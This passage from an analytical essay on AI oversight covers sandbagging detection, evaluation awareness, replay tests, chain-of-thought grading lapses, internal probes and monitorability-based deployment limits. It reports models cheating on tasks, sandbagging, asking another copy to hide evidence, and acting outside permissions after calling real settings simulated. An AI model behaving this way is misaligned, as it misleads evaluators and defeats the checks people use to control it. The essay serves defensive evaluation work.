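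The sceptic has a good case on deliberate hiding, because there is little evidence that models do it on their own initiative in ordinary use. But Taylor and colleagues were testing whether investigators could find models that sandbag. If a team can't find sandbaggers that it knows may be present, the lack of reported cases elsewhere is weak evidence that there are none. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol cheat on ordinary software tasks without being asked to, and the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

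Results from artificial settings can still be relevant, because a model that behaves badly only when it believes nothing is real can do harm if that belief is wrong. According to AISI, models from other developers have wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their permissions in real security incidents.

A developer can set a deployment limit without knowing the agent's intent. The calculation with Bayes' rule gives the same result whether a worsened agent passes because training favoured passing, because it recognised the test or because it was hiding something. Intent matters more for choosing a remedy.

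### More realistic tests

One way to reduce test recognition is to make tests resemble real use. In OpenAI's replay of staff tasks, Astra received each conversation up to the last step and continued it with simulated tools. Another model, asked to pick out the real continuation, chose Astra's 42.6 percent of the time; guessing at random would give 50 percent. Astra mentioned being tested in its reasoning in 9.6 percent of the replays, far less often than in Apollo's tests, but the rate in the original traffic was only 0.76 percent. If the agent in the earlier example recognized tests about 10 percent of the time, q would be 19 percent, and the chance that the agent was worse after a pass would be only 5 percent.

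Replays still carry traces of the model that produced them. Li and colleagues found that models rated records from Claude models as more like real use than records from GPT or Gemini models, whichever model did the rating. Replacing up to nine of the final messages did not remove the difference. They recommend using real conversations from the model family being tested, which is easier for a developer than for an outside evaluator.

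Everyday tasks also rarely give an agent the chance to do something catastrophic, so tests for the worst behaviour still need invented situations. The main indicator for the coding agent's limit counts unauthorised actions in real use, so the agent can't pass by recognising a test. But the count leaves out any actions the monitors miss.

### Keeping indicators out of training

If training rewards reasoning that looks innocent, the reasoning may become a poor guide to behaviour. OpenAI therefore tries to hide the chain of thought from the automated graders that assign rewards. METR credits OpenAI for this, since it reduces the pressure on a model to conceal its intentions.

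Keeping chains of thought out of the reward function is harder than it sounds. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, lists several lapses at Anthropic. In the largest, a technical error exposed about 8 percent of the chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The same error affected two earlier models. OpenAI has also reported accidentally grading chains of thought in several of its models. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still expects that enough of this training pressure would damage monitorability. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

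Astra shows that avoiding direct grading of the chain of thought isn't enough to keep it monitorable. OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant direct grading took place, but monitorability still fell.

Keeping an indicator out of training also conflicts with fixing the failures it detects. When the coding agent misbehaves, the developer will want to train it on those failures, and it will then do well on tests that repeat them. The developer could split each batch of failures at random, train on one half and keep the other for the release test. Each release test makes the second half less reliable for later tests, because a developer that keeps adjusting the agent until it passes has indirectly trained it on the test.

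### Reading internal states

A model's internal activity may show things that its written reasoning leaves out. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) probed this activity in six open-weight models. They built the probe from 16 pairs of prompts that told the model it was talking either to a real user or to an evaluator. In every model, the best version of the probe scored above 0.7 at separating test questions from real conversations, where guessing would score 0.5.

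At least 93.9 percent of each model's answers to questions from an honesty test contained no sign of evaluation awareness, and the probe's reading of a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention being tested. A developer therefore can't assume that a model is unaware of being tested just because its reasoning doesn't mention it. But artificially strengthening the internal signal made three of the four models tested this way talk about evaluation more, which suggests that the probe had found something that affects behaviour.

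A score slightly above 0.7 is too weak a basis for deciding how many hours an AI system may run unattended. In the sandbagging game, probes correctly identified one of the sandbagging models, but they also reacted to harmless quirks in models that weren't sandbagging. Probes seem more useful for choosing which cases people should examine. Outside evaluators can use them only if the developer grants access to the model's internals.

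### Monitorability as a separate trigger

METR says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because the models might have learned to evade detection. A rule based only on recorded misbehaviour would loosen the limit in that situation. A developer can guard against this by also tightening the limit when monitorability falls, even if recorded misbehaviour has not risen.

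Suppose, using invented values, that the coding agent's monitors normally detect 80 percent of planted unauthorised actions. The developer halves the permitted hours if detection falls below 60 percent, and ends unattended use if it falls below 40 percent. If detection drops to 50 percent and the recorded rate of unauthorised actions falls from 2 to 1.25 per 100,000 tasks, the true rate is still about 2.5. The recorded rate looks better, but the detection trigger cuts the limit from 8 hours to 4. Dividing the recorded rate by the detection rate would also reveal the problem, but would still allow 6 hours and 40 minutes. The larger cut makes sense because an agent that has become harder to monitor may hide its real misbehaviour better than it hides the planted actions.

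Restricting use won't make an agent's reasoning easier to follow, so this limit needs its own rule for when it can be lifted. The developer could improve the monitors or return to an earlier model. It could also use a smaller model that reasons for longer, which OpenAI found can match a larger one while being easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computing power this requires a monitorability tax.

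OpenAI has released many of its monitorability tests and added results for earlier models, so other developers could report the same measure. But a model may learn published tests in training or recognise them later, so a developer would also need a private set, preferably held by somebody else.

In Astra's system card, OpenAI promised not to accept further degradation of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate alignment, but it did not give a value for that limit. One company's limit would also leave its competitors free to build models that are harder to monitor. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' fears that Astra's design, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly, would encourage others to go further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. OpenAI is quite confident that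 the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting nonprofit, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.
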